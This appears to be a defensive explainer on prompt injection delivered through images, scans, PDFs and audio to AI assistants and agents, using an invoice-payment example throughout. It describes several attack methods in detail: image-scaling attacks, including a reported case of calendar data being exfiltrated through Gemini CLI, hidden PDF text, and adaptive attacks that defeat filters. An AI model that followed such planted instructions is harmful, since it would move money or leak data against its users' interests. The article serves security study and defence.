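# Input Sanitisation, OCR Policies and Tool-Gating Rules as Defences for AI Systems That Read Media

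## How instructions inside images and sound reach an AI system

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider places instructions in material that an AI model will read, intending them to replace or add to the user's request. The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, lists the attack first among risks to applications built on language models, as David C notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Media injection is the same attack delivered through an image, screenshot, scanned page, sound recording or video.

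The damage depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that follows an injected instruction gives a bad answer, while an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools, can send mail, overwrite files or click buttons on a screen. It does so by producing tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out.

A small firm might give an assistant access to its bank account. An employee photographs a supplier's invoice and asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant picks out the payee, the account number and the amount, and issues a tool call to the payment software. But somebody may have added a line of small print to the invoice telling the assistant to send the money to a different account. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) formalises this situation as a threat model in which the attacker controls one image but not the user's request, the developer's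 instructions, the list of tools or the chat history.

### From the photograph to the model

A photograph can go directly into a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input and produces text or tool calls. A VLM usually has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates each vector using the others, so that each includes some information about its patch's surroundings. The projector converts the updated vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and these converted vectors are called visual tokens.

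*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image-processing figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. The whole invoice, including the small print, enters the language model as 256 vectors. It is never converted to text along the way, so a filter that searches text for suspicious phrases cannot check it.

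Commercial services also tend to shrink large images before the model processes them. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. At one visual token per block of 28 by 28 pixels, it would use 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. This is over the limit, so the service reduces the image to 924 by 1,307 pixels, and the model processes a different picture from the one the employee looked at.

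The other common route is optical character recognition (OCR), in which software turns the text visible in an image into machine-readable characters and passes those to the model. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, sends a PDF directly to the model if the model can process files and otherwise defaults to an OCR engine. A developer who swaps one model for another can therefore change how the invoice arrives without intending to. In a third route, a separate model describes the picture in a few sentences, and the main model gets only that description. The small print then reaches the main model only if the captioning model includes it, and the captioning model is itself exposed to the attacker's text.

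If the supplier sends the invoice as a PDF, the model receives both an image of each page and the text stored in the file, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same practice for PDFs, while other documents, such as Word files, are supplied as text only. If a developer lowers the image detail, OpenAI still includes the extracted text. The image and the text may not match, and a person who opens the file sees only the displayed page.

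If the invoice is on a supplier's web portal, a browser agent may similarly receive both a screenshot and the page's code, which can contain comments, metadata and hidden elements that never appear on the screen. If the supplier leaves a voice message about the invoice, either a speech recogniser transcribes it and passes the text to the model, or a model with an audio encoder turns the sound into tokens, much as a vision encoder does with pixels.

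### Why the model has no built-in boundary

All these routes end in the same place. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes the input of a typical VLM as a single sequence,

$$H^0 = (v_1, \dots, v_{N_V},\ t_1, \dots, t_{N_T}),$$

where the $v$'s are the visual tokens of the image, the $t$'s are the tokens of the user's typed instruction, and $N_V$ and $N_T$ count them. Every item is a vector of the same length, and the same layers of the language model process all of them together. The employee's request is somewhere among the $t$'s and the attacker's small print is somewhere among the $v$'s. Nothing in the arithmetic gives the first group authority over the second. Chat formats do add markers to show where a user's turn begins, but the markers are tokens too, and they work only as well as the model has learned to respect them.

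Older software had a comparable problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a surname and the database runs it. Parameterised queries ended this where developers used them, because the program fixes the command first and supplies the surname separately, so the database engine can never interpret the surname as a command. David C argues that language models offer no place to put such a fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to compare it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a program into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The invoice assistant fits this description because it can move the firm's money, and a supplier who can't do that can still write to it.

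Even without a boundary, models often ignore stray instructions, so not every injection works. Chen and colleagues suggest that a VLM may treat words more as data when they appear in an image than when they are typed. But this would be a tendency learned in training, and it would have exceptions.

Fraud can also work without injection. If a crook prints the wrong account number on an invoice, an assistant that perfectly follows an employee's request to pay it will pay the crook. Checking the payment would help here, but separating data from instructions would not, because the false account number is itself data.

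### Three places to put a rule

Sanitisation software alters, filters or rejects the input before the model reads it. For the invoice, it could recompress the photograph, discard a PDF's embedded text, or run a detector, which is a classifier or a prompted model that checks whether an input contains an injection. This is difficult because the software has to remove or recognise the added line while leaving the amount due intact, and both are printed on the same sheet of paper.

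Once software or a model has read text out of an image, an OCR policy governs how that text passes to the model and what it is allowed to trigger. A strict policy for the invoice might keep only the payee, account number and sum, each in a fixed format, and discard all other text. A looser one might pass on the full text with a provenance label, which records where the text came from so that later rules can take this into account.

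A tool gate, the last defence to act, is a rule outside the model that allows, blocks or holds a tool call for approval. The firm could allow payments only to accounts already in its supplier register and hold all others for the employee to approve. This rule applies whether or not the invoice contains an injection, and it also stops the crook with the false account number, but it causes a delay whenever the firm takes on a new supplier. David C wants designers to focus more on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do and less on keeping malicious content away from the model.

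Training a model to ignore instructions in outside material, or steering its internal activity so that it does, is a different approach because it changes the model rather than the rules around it.

### How to judge a defence

The main figure is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends heavily on how the goal is defined. Chen and colleagues count a tool attack as successful only if the model issues a genuine tool call with the exact function name and arguments, so a single spelling error can make it fail. Other studies count an attack as successful if the model prints a chosen phrase. An ASR of 10% under the first definition could be a much worse result for the defender than 30% under the second.

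An ASR also means little without utility, which is how well the system does its ordinary work with the defence on. An assistant that refuses every invoice has an ASR of zero but processes none of them. Detectors are also measured by their true positive rate, the share of injected inputs they flag, and their false positive rate, the share of clean inputs they flag by mistake. If the firm handles 1,000 clean invoices a month, a false positive rate of 2% delays about 20 of them. Making the detector stricter usually raises both rates.

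Many evaluations replay a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack against the defence under test. A defence can perform far worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. The best evidence for this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

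"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences for text, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The defences used special prompts, training against known attacks, separate detectors, or tests that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. Each was attacked repeatedly, with every attempt scored and revised, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods or human contestants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

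Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive search also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would have flagged many harmless ones too.

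The conditions favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing budgets, and in the detector tests they fed the detector's own confidence score back to the search. A supplier sending a doctored invoice would rarely have these advantages. But a human competition with over 500 participants, who had only limited feedback, also produced successful attacks on every defence it covered. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The figures concern text, so they don't carry over directly to images. All 12 defences also rely on a model judging or responding correctly, and none is a fixed limit on which tools may run. The results therefore count against detectors and protective prompts but provide little evidence about tool gates. The team still saw some use for detectors in blocking unsophisticated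 or opportunistic attacks.

A low success rate is more dangerous when an attacker can make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 5% and 20 attempts, this is about 64%. The attempts could be 20 invoices to one firm or one invoice to each of 20 firms that use the same assistant, and in either case the attacker can expect one payment on average. A defence that cuts $p$ to 1% lowers the chance for 20 attempts to about 18%, but invoices are cheap to send, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts is back at 63%.

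This is the reasoning behind the programmer Simon Willison's remark that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless". The remark goes a little far, because real attempts are not independent. The same invoice sent twice may well fail twice for the same reason, although an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The defender can also learn from failures. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and a firm that notices the third blocked payment can respond before the twentieth.

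### How common injection is on the open web

People now attempt injection outside the laboratory, though the attempts found so far are mostly crude. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers matched known phrases, had the company's Gemini model classify the hits, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, none of which they thought sophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post does not include the number of pages behind that percentage.

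The security company Forcepoint reported the same week on ten verified cases from live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one close to the invoice example, in which a comment in the page's code contained a complete instruction to pay $5,000 through PayPal. Only an agent that received the code would have read it, because comments do not appear in a screenshot. Forcepoint picked out the ten cases while hunting for threats, so they do not show how common such attacks are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the two reports, noted that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

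*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common injections are on the web. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. Of 27,860 hits, they confirmed 12,075 as real injections, spread over 9,676 pages. That rate, about 8 pages in a million, is best read as a minimum because a phrase search misses unusual wording. Across their full collection, which included two further sources, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many had purposes other than theft, such as protecting a site's content from AI systems or detecting bots. When the team asked 13 models to summarise such pages, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the input kept the page's structure.

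Because injected pages are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases it finds. At 8 injected pages in a million, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 harmless pages for every 8 injected ones. Google had a similar problem, as most of its first hits were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

All three searches looked for phrases in web text and page code. They did not cover audio recordings or the words inside images, so they would have missed a photographed invoice with an added line and cannot show how often anyone tries that.

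## What published guidance tells developers to do

OWASP and the NCSC publish advice on prompt injection for developers. OWASP gives countermeasures for each risk in its ranking and has a cheat sheet of defences with sample code. The NCSC's advice is the post by David C, who aligned his steps with a European baseline standard for AI security. None of this advice is legally binding, but *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from Respan, which sells AI testing, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline. If those documents neglect images, a firm could pass an audit without anyone checking how its assistant handles a photographed invoice.

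### Where images and sound come in

OWASP has warned about images since the 2025 edition of its list, which dates from November 2024. In that edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that attackers could hide instructions in an image that accompanies harmless text, and that current techniques might struggle to detect or stop this. It offers no defence specific to images and calls for more research.

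OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. The prompt-injection entry now covers "cross-modal" attacks, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) defines as instructions hidden in images, audio or video. Invicti, a security vendor, calls this route "mostly undefended", but this is its own judgement, not OWASP's. These attacks share an entry with text injections, such as those in emails. OWASP did not give them their own category because, according to Respan, it thought thin new categories would splinter the list.

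David C's post uses emails from strangers and a CV with hidden text as its examples, and does not mention images or sound. His central argument still applies to images because it depends on how models process tokens, whatever their source.

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists hidden text in images, document metadata and hidden document layers among the ways an injection can arrive, but all its defensive code handles text. It has no step for stripping metadata from files or extracting text from images so that a filter can check it. The closest it comes is a line advising developers to filter suspicious markup in documents. If a developer added the cheat sheet's code to an assistant that receives photographs directly, the filter would check only the user's typed request.

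### Whether filtering can be the main defence

The cheat sheet's sample filter rejects any text that matches one of four stock attack phrases. To catch deliberate misspellings, it also looks for scrambled versions of six words, including "system" and "delete", but the code as written matches the correct spellings too. If the filter checked text that OCR had extracted from invoices, it would reject a bill for a heating system but accept small print that gave a different bank account in ordinary office language. OWASP presents the code as an illustration, and a careful developer would fix the spelling check, but better code would still let the small print through.

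David C advises developers to be wary of any such blocking of known bad content, since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. OWASP's cheat sheet lists input filtering first among its primary defences, but it also explains why filters eventually fail. It cites tests by Hughes and colleagues of a method that generates many variations of a forbidden request until one works. With enough attempts, the method succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were jailbreaks of models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models or for injection. OWASP concludes from the tests that a persistent attacker can systematically defeat content filters and that limits on the number of requests only raise the attacker's costs.

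The 2026 list has a different emphasis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's view that the most effective approach is to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Invicti quotes a blunter line from the list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." David C similarly warns developers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Both OWASP and David C now treat filtering as a way to reduce the number of attacks that get through.

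Rempe (2025), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, describes the approach of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, to prompt injection as layered, with hardened input handling as the first item. Layering is sensible, but its value depends on whether the layers fail on different inputs. If an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but still 10% when the same attacks get past both.

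Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* advises against checking an AI system with a model from the same family, because the two will share blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, so its advice calls for some caution, but the argument seems right. The argument also supports combining a filter with a fixed rule in ordinary code, because wording that fools a model has no effect on a list of approved bank accounts.

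### Marking what came from outside

Both bodies tell developers to separate outside content from their own instructions. David C suggests putting that content inside XML tags, which are paired labels that mark where text begins and ends, and he cites Microsoft's finding that marking data makes injection harder. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, failed against the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues. This is consistent with David C's claim that marking only reduces the chance of a successful injection, but it means developers shouldn't rely on marking to protect a payment.

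OWASP's version puts the developer's instructions and the user's data under separate headings and tells the model to treat the data only as data. It refers readers to StruQ, a research method with a similar layout. But StruQ also trains the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part. OWASP's sample code omits this training, so StruQ's results are weak evidence that headings alone work.

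Tags are also harder to use with images, because software can put them around a picture but not between the words inside it. A scanned invoice may include the supplier's print and a manager's handwritten approval. Tagging the whole scan would mark the approval as untrusted too, while leaving it untagged would give the supplier's small print the same standing as the approval.

### Limiting what the system can do

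The guidance is most consistent about tools. OWASP moved "excessive agency", its term for giving a model more power than the job needs, from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. Respan attributes the problem to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For example, an add-on that only needs to read a mailbox may also be able to send from it, or a connection meant for reading a database may use an account that can change and delete records.

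OWASP recommends keeping passwords and the power to change things in trusted code, outside the model. A policy engine then acts as a tool gate, applying fixed rules to each privileged action and its arguments just before the action runs. For the invoice assistant, it could check the amount against the purchase order as well as the account number against the supplier register. The cheat sheet includes a similar measure, validating tool calls against the user's permissions and the current session.

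These checks would also catch honest mistakes, such as a misread digit in an account number.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which he takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. A supplier can't move the firm's money, so an assistant that has read a supplier's invoice can't either. Applied literally, the rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had read. The developer would have to use a model with no access to payments to read the invoice and return the payee, account and amount. Ordinary code or an employee would then decide whether to pay.

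The rule is harder to apply to a screenshot. An email has a sender, but a screenshot can show the user's calendar, a stranger's message and an advertisement together. Unless the software knows which party supplied each part of the screen, the safe choice is to limit the agent to the privileges of the least trusted one. On many web pages, a browser agent could then do little more than read.

OWASP also divides its advice by what the system can do. Its list for language models covers a model used as a component of an application. Once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, OWASP directs developers to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. For example, an assistant that only extracts figures from invoices falls under the first list, but both lists apply if it also pays the invoices.

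### Asking a person first

According to SC Media, OWASP also advises requiring the user's explicit confirmation before the model can trigger any irreversible action. *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, likewise recommends that a person confirm risky actions, such as sending emails outside the organisation. It also suggests using AI tools for drafting and summarising while people review sensitive actions and decisions.

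Unlike OWASP's written guidance, the cheat sheet's sample code decides whether to ask a person by scoring the words in the request. Each of six words, such as "password" or "admin", adds one point, and each of three stock attack phrases adds two. A total of three sends the request for review. An employee's request to pay an invoice would score zero, however large the sum. The code has no rule based on the action, so it would not stop a payment to an unknown account. Developers who want the protection described in the written guidance would need to attach the approval step to the tool call.

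### The measures side by side

The table compares OWASP's advice with David C's and lists the evidence they cite. The last row covers two measures aimed specifically at media.

| Measure | OWASP | David C | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter known attack phrases | Recommends it, but concedes that persistent attackers will get through | Advises wariness | Jailbreak tests, which count against filters |
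| Mark outside content as data | Recommends it | Recommends it as a way to make attacks harder | Research on text: StruQ and Microsoft's work |
| Give the model fewer tools and permissions | Recommends it | Recommends dropping to the privileges of the content's author | Mostly general security practice |
| Check actions with fixed rules outside the model | Recommends it | Recommends it | Design research by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, cited by David C |
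| Ask a person before risky actions | Recommends it | Does not mention it | No test; OWASP links to OpenAI's advice |
| Log the model's activity and watch for anomalies | Recommends it | Recommends it, including failed tool calls | David C's reasoning that attackers need several tries |
| Screen words read from images; strip metadata | Absent from the cheat sheet | Does not mention it | None |

### How far the evidence reaches

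The cheat sheet and David C's post cite no test of a defence on images or sound. OWASP links to research on visual prompt injection, but for examples of the attack. The marking research is about text, and its results may not transfer to words inside a picture.

Most of the advice about tools is older than language models. Mend.io notes that security teams have had least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs), short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval of irreversible steps for twenty years. The lack of an image test matters less here than it does for filters. If the assistant has no tool for editing the supplier register, an injected instruction can't make it call one, whether the instruction arrives in an email, a photograph or a voice message. A firm would also want to know how many legitimate payments a rule holds up and how often a busy employee approves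 a bad one, but neither OWASP's cheat sheet nor David C's post includes these figures.

In 2026, OWASP checked its ranking against recorded incidents for the first time. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for the rest. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have ranked outside the top ten on incidents alone.

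OWASP's project leads attribute the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. This may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or under-reported. For example, a firm that paid the wrong account might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. Invicti's claim that low counts "mean the defenses are working" goes further than the data allow.

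The 2026 edition also has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including two from NIST, the US standards institute. The mapping saves compliance teams some effort, but it is not evidence that a measure works.

Developers could fill some of these gaps by testing their own systems, and OWASP tells them to do so. The test in its cheat sheet sends 14 sample text attacks and reports the share that the system refuses. It includes no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. The attacks are also fixed, so a good score does not show how the system would handle an adaptive attack. For an assistant that reads invoices, a developer would need to add photographs and scans, with and without injected instructions, and count wrong payments as well as refusals.

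## Resized images and hidden document text

An employee can check an invoice for odd instructions before giving it to the assistant, but this helps only if the assistant receives what the employee saw. An attacker can hide instructions from the employee in a PDF's stored text, or in an image where they appear only after the system automatically shrinks it.

### How a smaller image can show something else

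Software shrinks an image by resampling, which means calculating each pixel of the small image from one or more pixels of the large one. Take a row of 12 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 100 for white:

$$90\ \ 10\ \ 90\ \ 90\ \ |\ \ 90\ \ 90\ \ 90\ \ 90\ \ |\ \ 90\ \ 10\ \ 90\ \ 90$$

To shrink this row to three pixels, the software must turn each group of four into one. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each group. If it keeps the second, the small row is 10, 90, 10, which is mostly dark even though the large row is light with two dark specks. When software shrinks a whole image fourfold in each direction this way, it discards 15 of every 16 pixels. Anyone who controls the remaining pixels can therefore determine what the small image shows while barely changing the large one.

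Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic, take weighted averages of nearby pixels, but the weights can be very uneven. If the second pixel in each group had 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the small row would be 34, 90, 34, which still has strong contrast. A plain average would give 70, 90, 70, a much fainter pattern.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this effect against AI products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once the product had shrunk them. The attack worked on Gemini CLI, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI service from another company. The researchers first had to work out how each product resampled images, because an image made for one method may not work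 against another. They reported demonstrations but no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is.

The risk also depends on how much the image shrinks. The scanned A4 page described earlier went from 1,075 pixels wide to 924, and nearest neighbour would keep about 74% of its pixels, which leaves little room to hide anything. It would keep only about 5% of the pixels in a photograph shrunk from 4,000 pixels wide to the same width.

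### How calendar data left the system

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models. It connected the program to Zapier, a service that carries out actions in other applications. The connection used an MCP server, which is software that offers tools to a model in a standard format. When the user uploaded an image, the program did not preview the smaller version that the model received. The model followed the instructions in that version and made tool calls through Zapier that sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

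These calls ran without anyone's approval because a setting named "trust" was on. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, this setting skips all confirmations for a server's tools and is off by default. The researchers used the default configuration for the Zapier server, which turned the setting on. The weakness therefore came from combining the two products, because accepting Zapier's default removed the protection of Gemini CLI's.

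The setting also applies to a whole server, so it automatically approves both reading a calendar entry and emailing a stranger. The documentation describes finer controls, including lists of permitted and excluded tools. A user who only wanted the model to read the calendar could have excluded the tools that send email.

Google described its general security model for Gemini CLI when it responded to a different flaw, which the security firm Tracebit reported in June 2025 and Google fixed that July. In a statement quoted by SC Media, Google emphasised sandboxing, which confines what a program can do on the user's computer, and a red warning for anyone who runs the program without it. Tracebit pointed out that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. A sandbox would probably not have helped in the calendar case, because the data was already in an online service and left through an approved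 connection.

### Older defences and newer tests

Resizing attacks are older than the current AI products. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, trace them to a 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues, who used them to make image classifiers give wrong answers. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) sets out two conditions for success. If $S$ is a harmless image, $T$ is the image the attacker wants the model to receive, and $A$ is the doctored file, then

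$$A \approx S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{scale}(A) \approx T.$$

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the attacker needs to know the resampling method and the final size but nothing about the model. Switching to a better model therefore doesn't remove the problem, and a model that reads small text more accurately could make it worse.

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent these attacks. The first uses a resampling method that gives every pixel equal weight, like the plain average above. The second repairs the image before resizing, by replacing the pixels that resampling depends on with typical values from their neighbours. In the toy row, this would turn both dark specks into 90s. *Decamouflage* (2020) objects that the first defence is incompatible with existing scaling algorithms and that the second lowers image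 quality. On invoices, that could lead to misread amounts, because a decimal point may be only a few dark pixels on a white background.

Other researchers tried to detect doctored images instead. One check shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The toy row would become four 10s, four 90s and four 10s, which is very different from the original. An ordinary photograph would lose some detail but still resemble the original.

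These defences date from when the target was usually a classifier, and the more recent tests on VLMs vary in quality. Zeeshan and Satti revised their images after each response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used only 20 images and one model. They report a success rate of 84.5% in the abstract, but 87% and 91% for the two search methods in the results section. They recommend comparing an image at several sizes but did not test that or any other defence.

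Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 textured scenes containing hidden instructions and showed them to four commercial models. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the hidden words only after the image was shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels. The prompt asked what text was visible, and the test measured whether the models could read the instructions, not whether they followed them.

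| Size after shrinking (pixels) | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack was therefore mainly a problem when images were shrunk drastically, which few services would do to an invoice. Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on web pages and gave two agents tasks there. Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden instructions in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for the baseline images. GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions rose from 1.67% with the baseline images to 3.67%. Over 300 cases, that is about five or six extra harmful actions per agent.

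The team also tested whether ordinary image processing would remove the instructions, using 100 images and a smaller open model. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. Plain averaging, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking left the rate between 67% and 69%. (Chen and colleagues also tried compression and blurring, but against instructions visible at full size.)

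The older defences probably failed because these images hide words differently. In the toy row, the message depends on isolated pixels, which averaging dilutes. But consider a row in which every group has a busy texture and some groups are darker overall:

$$20\ \ 80\ \ 20\ \ 80\ \ |\ \ 60\ \ 100\ \ 60\ \ 100\ \ |\ \ 20\ \ 80\ \ 20\ \ 80$$

A plain average gives 50, 80, 50. Averaging here removes the texture that made the dark-light-dark pattern hard to notice but leaves the pattern. This supports Trail of Bits' advice against trying to solve the problem by choosing the least vulnerable resampling method.

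Zhao and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, a detector that compares what a model reads in the full-size image with what it reads in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resampling methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the full-size version appears consistently in the smaller ones. On 70 attack images, it cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The team then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining. On 40 new images, the attack success rate was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

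ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the test, but with so small a sample, its actual false positive rate could be up to about 4%. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 invoices a month could have up to 40 payments delayed, though none of the harmless images were invoices. Each check reads the image ten times, and the team did not report how long this takes. The test also included only one round of adaptation, far less than the persistent search Nasr and colleagues used against text defences, so 15.0% is probably not the worst case.

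### Which remedy deserves the most weight

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. This removes the cause, since the person and the model then get the same pixels. Users would have to shrink large photographs before uploading them, which could reveal the hidden instructions on their own screens. Developers also have to know the model provider's limits, because the provider may shrink an image that the developer's software left alone. Where some shrinking is unavoidable, the figures from Zhao and colleagues suggest that mild shrinking provides much of the benefit.

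If the software does transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version the model will receive, even in command-line programs. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one, so even a user who checked carefully could be falsely reassured. A preview is practical when someone uploads a single picture, but it offers little protection when software processes 1,000 invoices overnight or an agent takes a new screenshot every few seconds.

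The company most strongly recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. In the calendar case, a user who had just uploaded a picture would have seen a request to send their data to an unfamiliar address. Confirmation doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the instructions, so it also covers the images that defeated the older filters.

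This rule is harder to apply than it sounds because a tool gate receives the model's call but not the text that led to it. The safe version holds every sensitive call for approval once an outside image has entered the session. For the invoice assistant, that would mean holding every payment, and a person who approves requests all day may stop reading them. Automatically approving payments to accounts in the supplier register would leave fewer requests to read.

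Trail of Bits did not test any of the three remedies, but confirmation matters most where the agent can send data or money, because the other two address only differences between the large image and the small one. Limiting upload size is still worthwhile because it removes one way to hide instructions and doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

### When a document's text differs from its page

A PDF file specifies the position, font, size and colour of each character. Text-extraction software collects the characters but may ignore how they look. White text on a white page can therefore reach the model, as can tiny text and text that lies beyond the edge of the page, underneath a picture or in a layer that the viewer doesn't display. A doctored font can also display one character while the file stores another.

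Extraction programs also differ in which text they extract. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found that ChatGPT could read some off-page text that a widely used extraction tool ignored. A firm that screens an invoice with one tool and then sends the original file to an AI service may therefore screen different text from what the model receives.

People already hide instructions in documents. Murray cites an early example from March 2023, when the researcher Mark Riedl put white text on his web page and got Microsoft's Bing to give false information about him. By 2025 some researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts, in case a reviewer used an AI model to help judge the paper. Zhicheng Lin reported 18 such preprints, with text meant to produce a favourable review. The organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, also found hidden prompts in papers they had accepted.

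In one manuscript that Murray found, the hidden text was meant to detect AI reviewers rather than to get a better review. It was an instruction for any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase. Murray also found many CVs with hidden text, most of it recommending the candidate. A defence that looks for hidden text can treat all these cases alike, without having to work out the author's motive.

### Comparing the page with its text

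Murray's program, PhantomLint, checks PDFs and web pages by comparing the stored text with what a reader would see. It works in four steps:

1. It divides the stored text into blocks and uses a small language model to look for passages similar in meaning to ten typical injection phrases.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the part of the page where the block should appear and makes an image of that area.
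3. It runs OCR on the image and lists the words that are in the stored text but missing from the OCR result.
4. It reports a hidden prompt if the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage.

The program checks only a small area because the same text may be visible elsewhere on the page. A paper about prompt injection, for example, might quote an attack phrase and also hide a copy of it in white. If the program compared the whole page, OCR would find the quoted phrase and the program would wrongly treat the hidden copy as visible.

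This method does not depend on how someone hid the text. It also accepts harmless searchable PDFs that a ban on invisible text would reject. Many scanners create these PDFs by placing an invisible layer of text over the picture of the page. OCR finds the same words in the picture, so the comparison does not flag the file.

The OCR software has to read about as well as a person. If it misses words that a person can see, harmless text looks hidden, and if it reads words that a person can't, hidden text looks visible. The software Murray used could read almost-white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

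Murray first tested the program on 26 purpose-made documents that hid text in nine ways, and it found the hidden prompt in every one. It also found all 113 hidden prompts in a collection of real documents, mostly CVs and preprints. To measure false alarms, Murray ran it on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It wrongly flagged three, or about 0.09%. At that rate, a firm that receives 1,000 invoices a month would get about one false alarm a month, though the rate may be different for invoices than for research papers.

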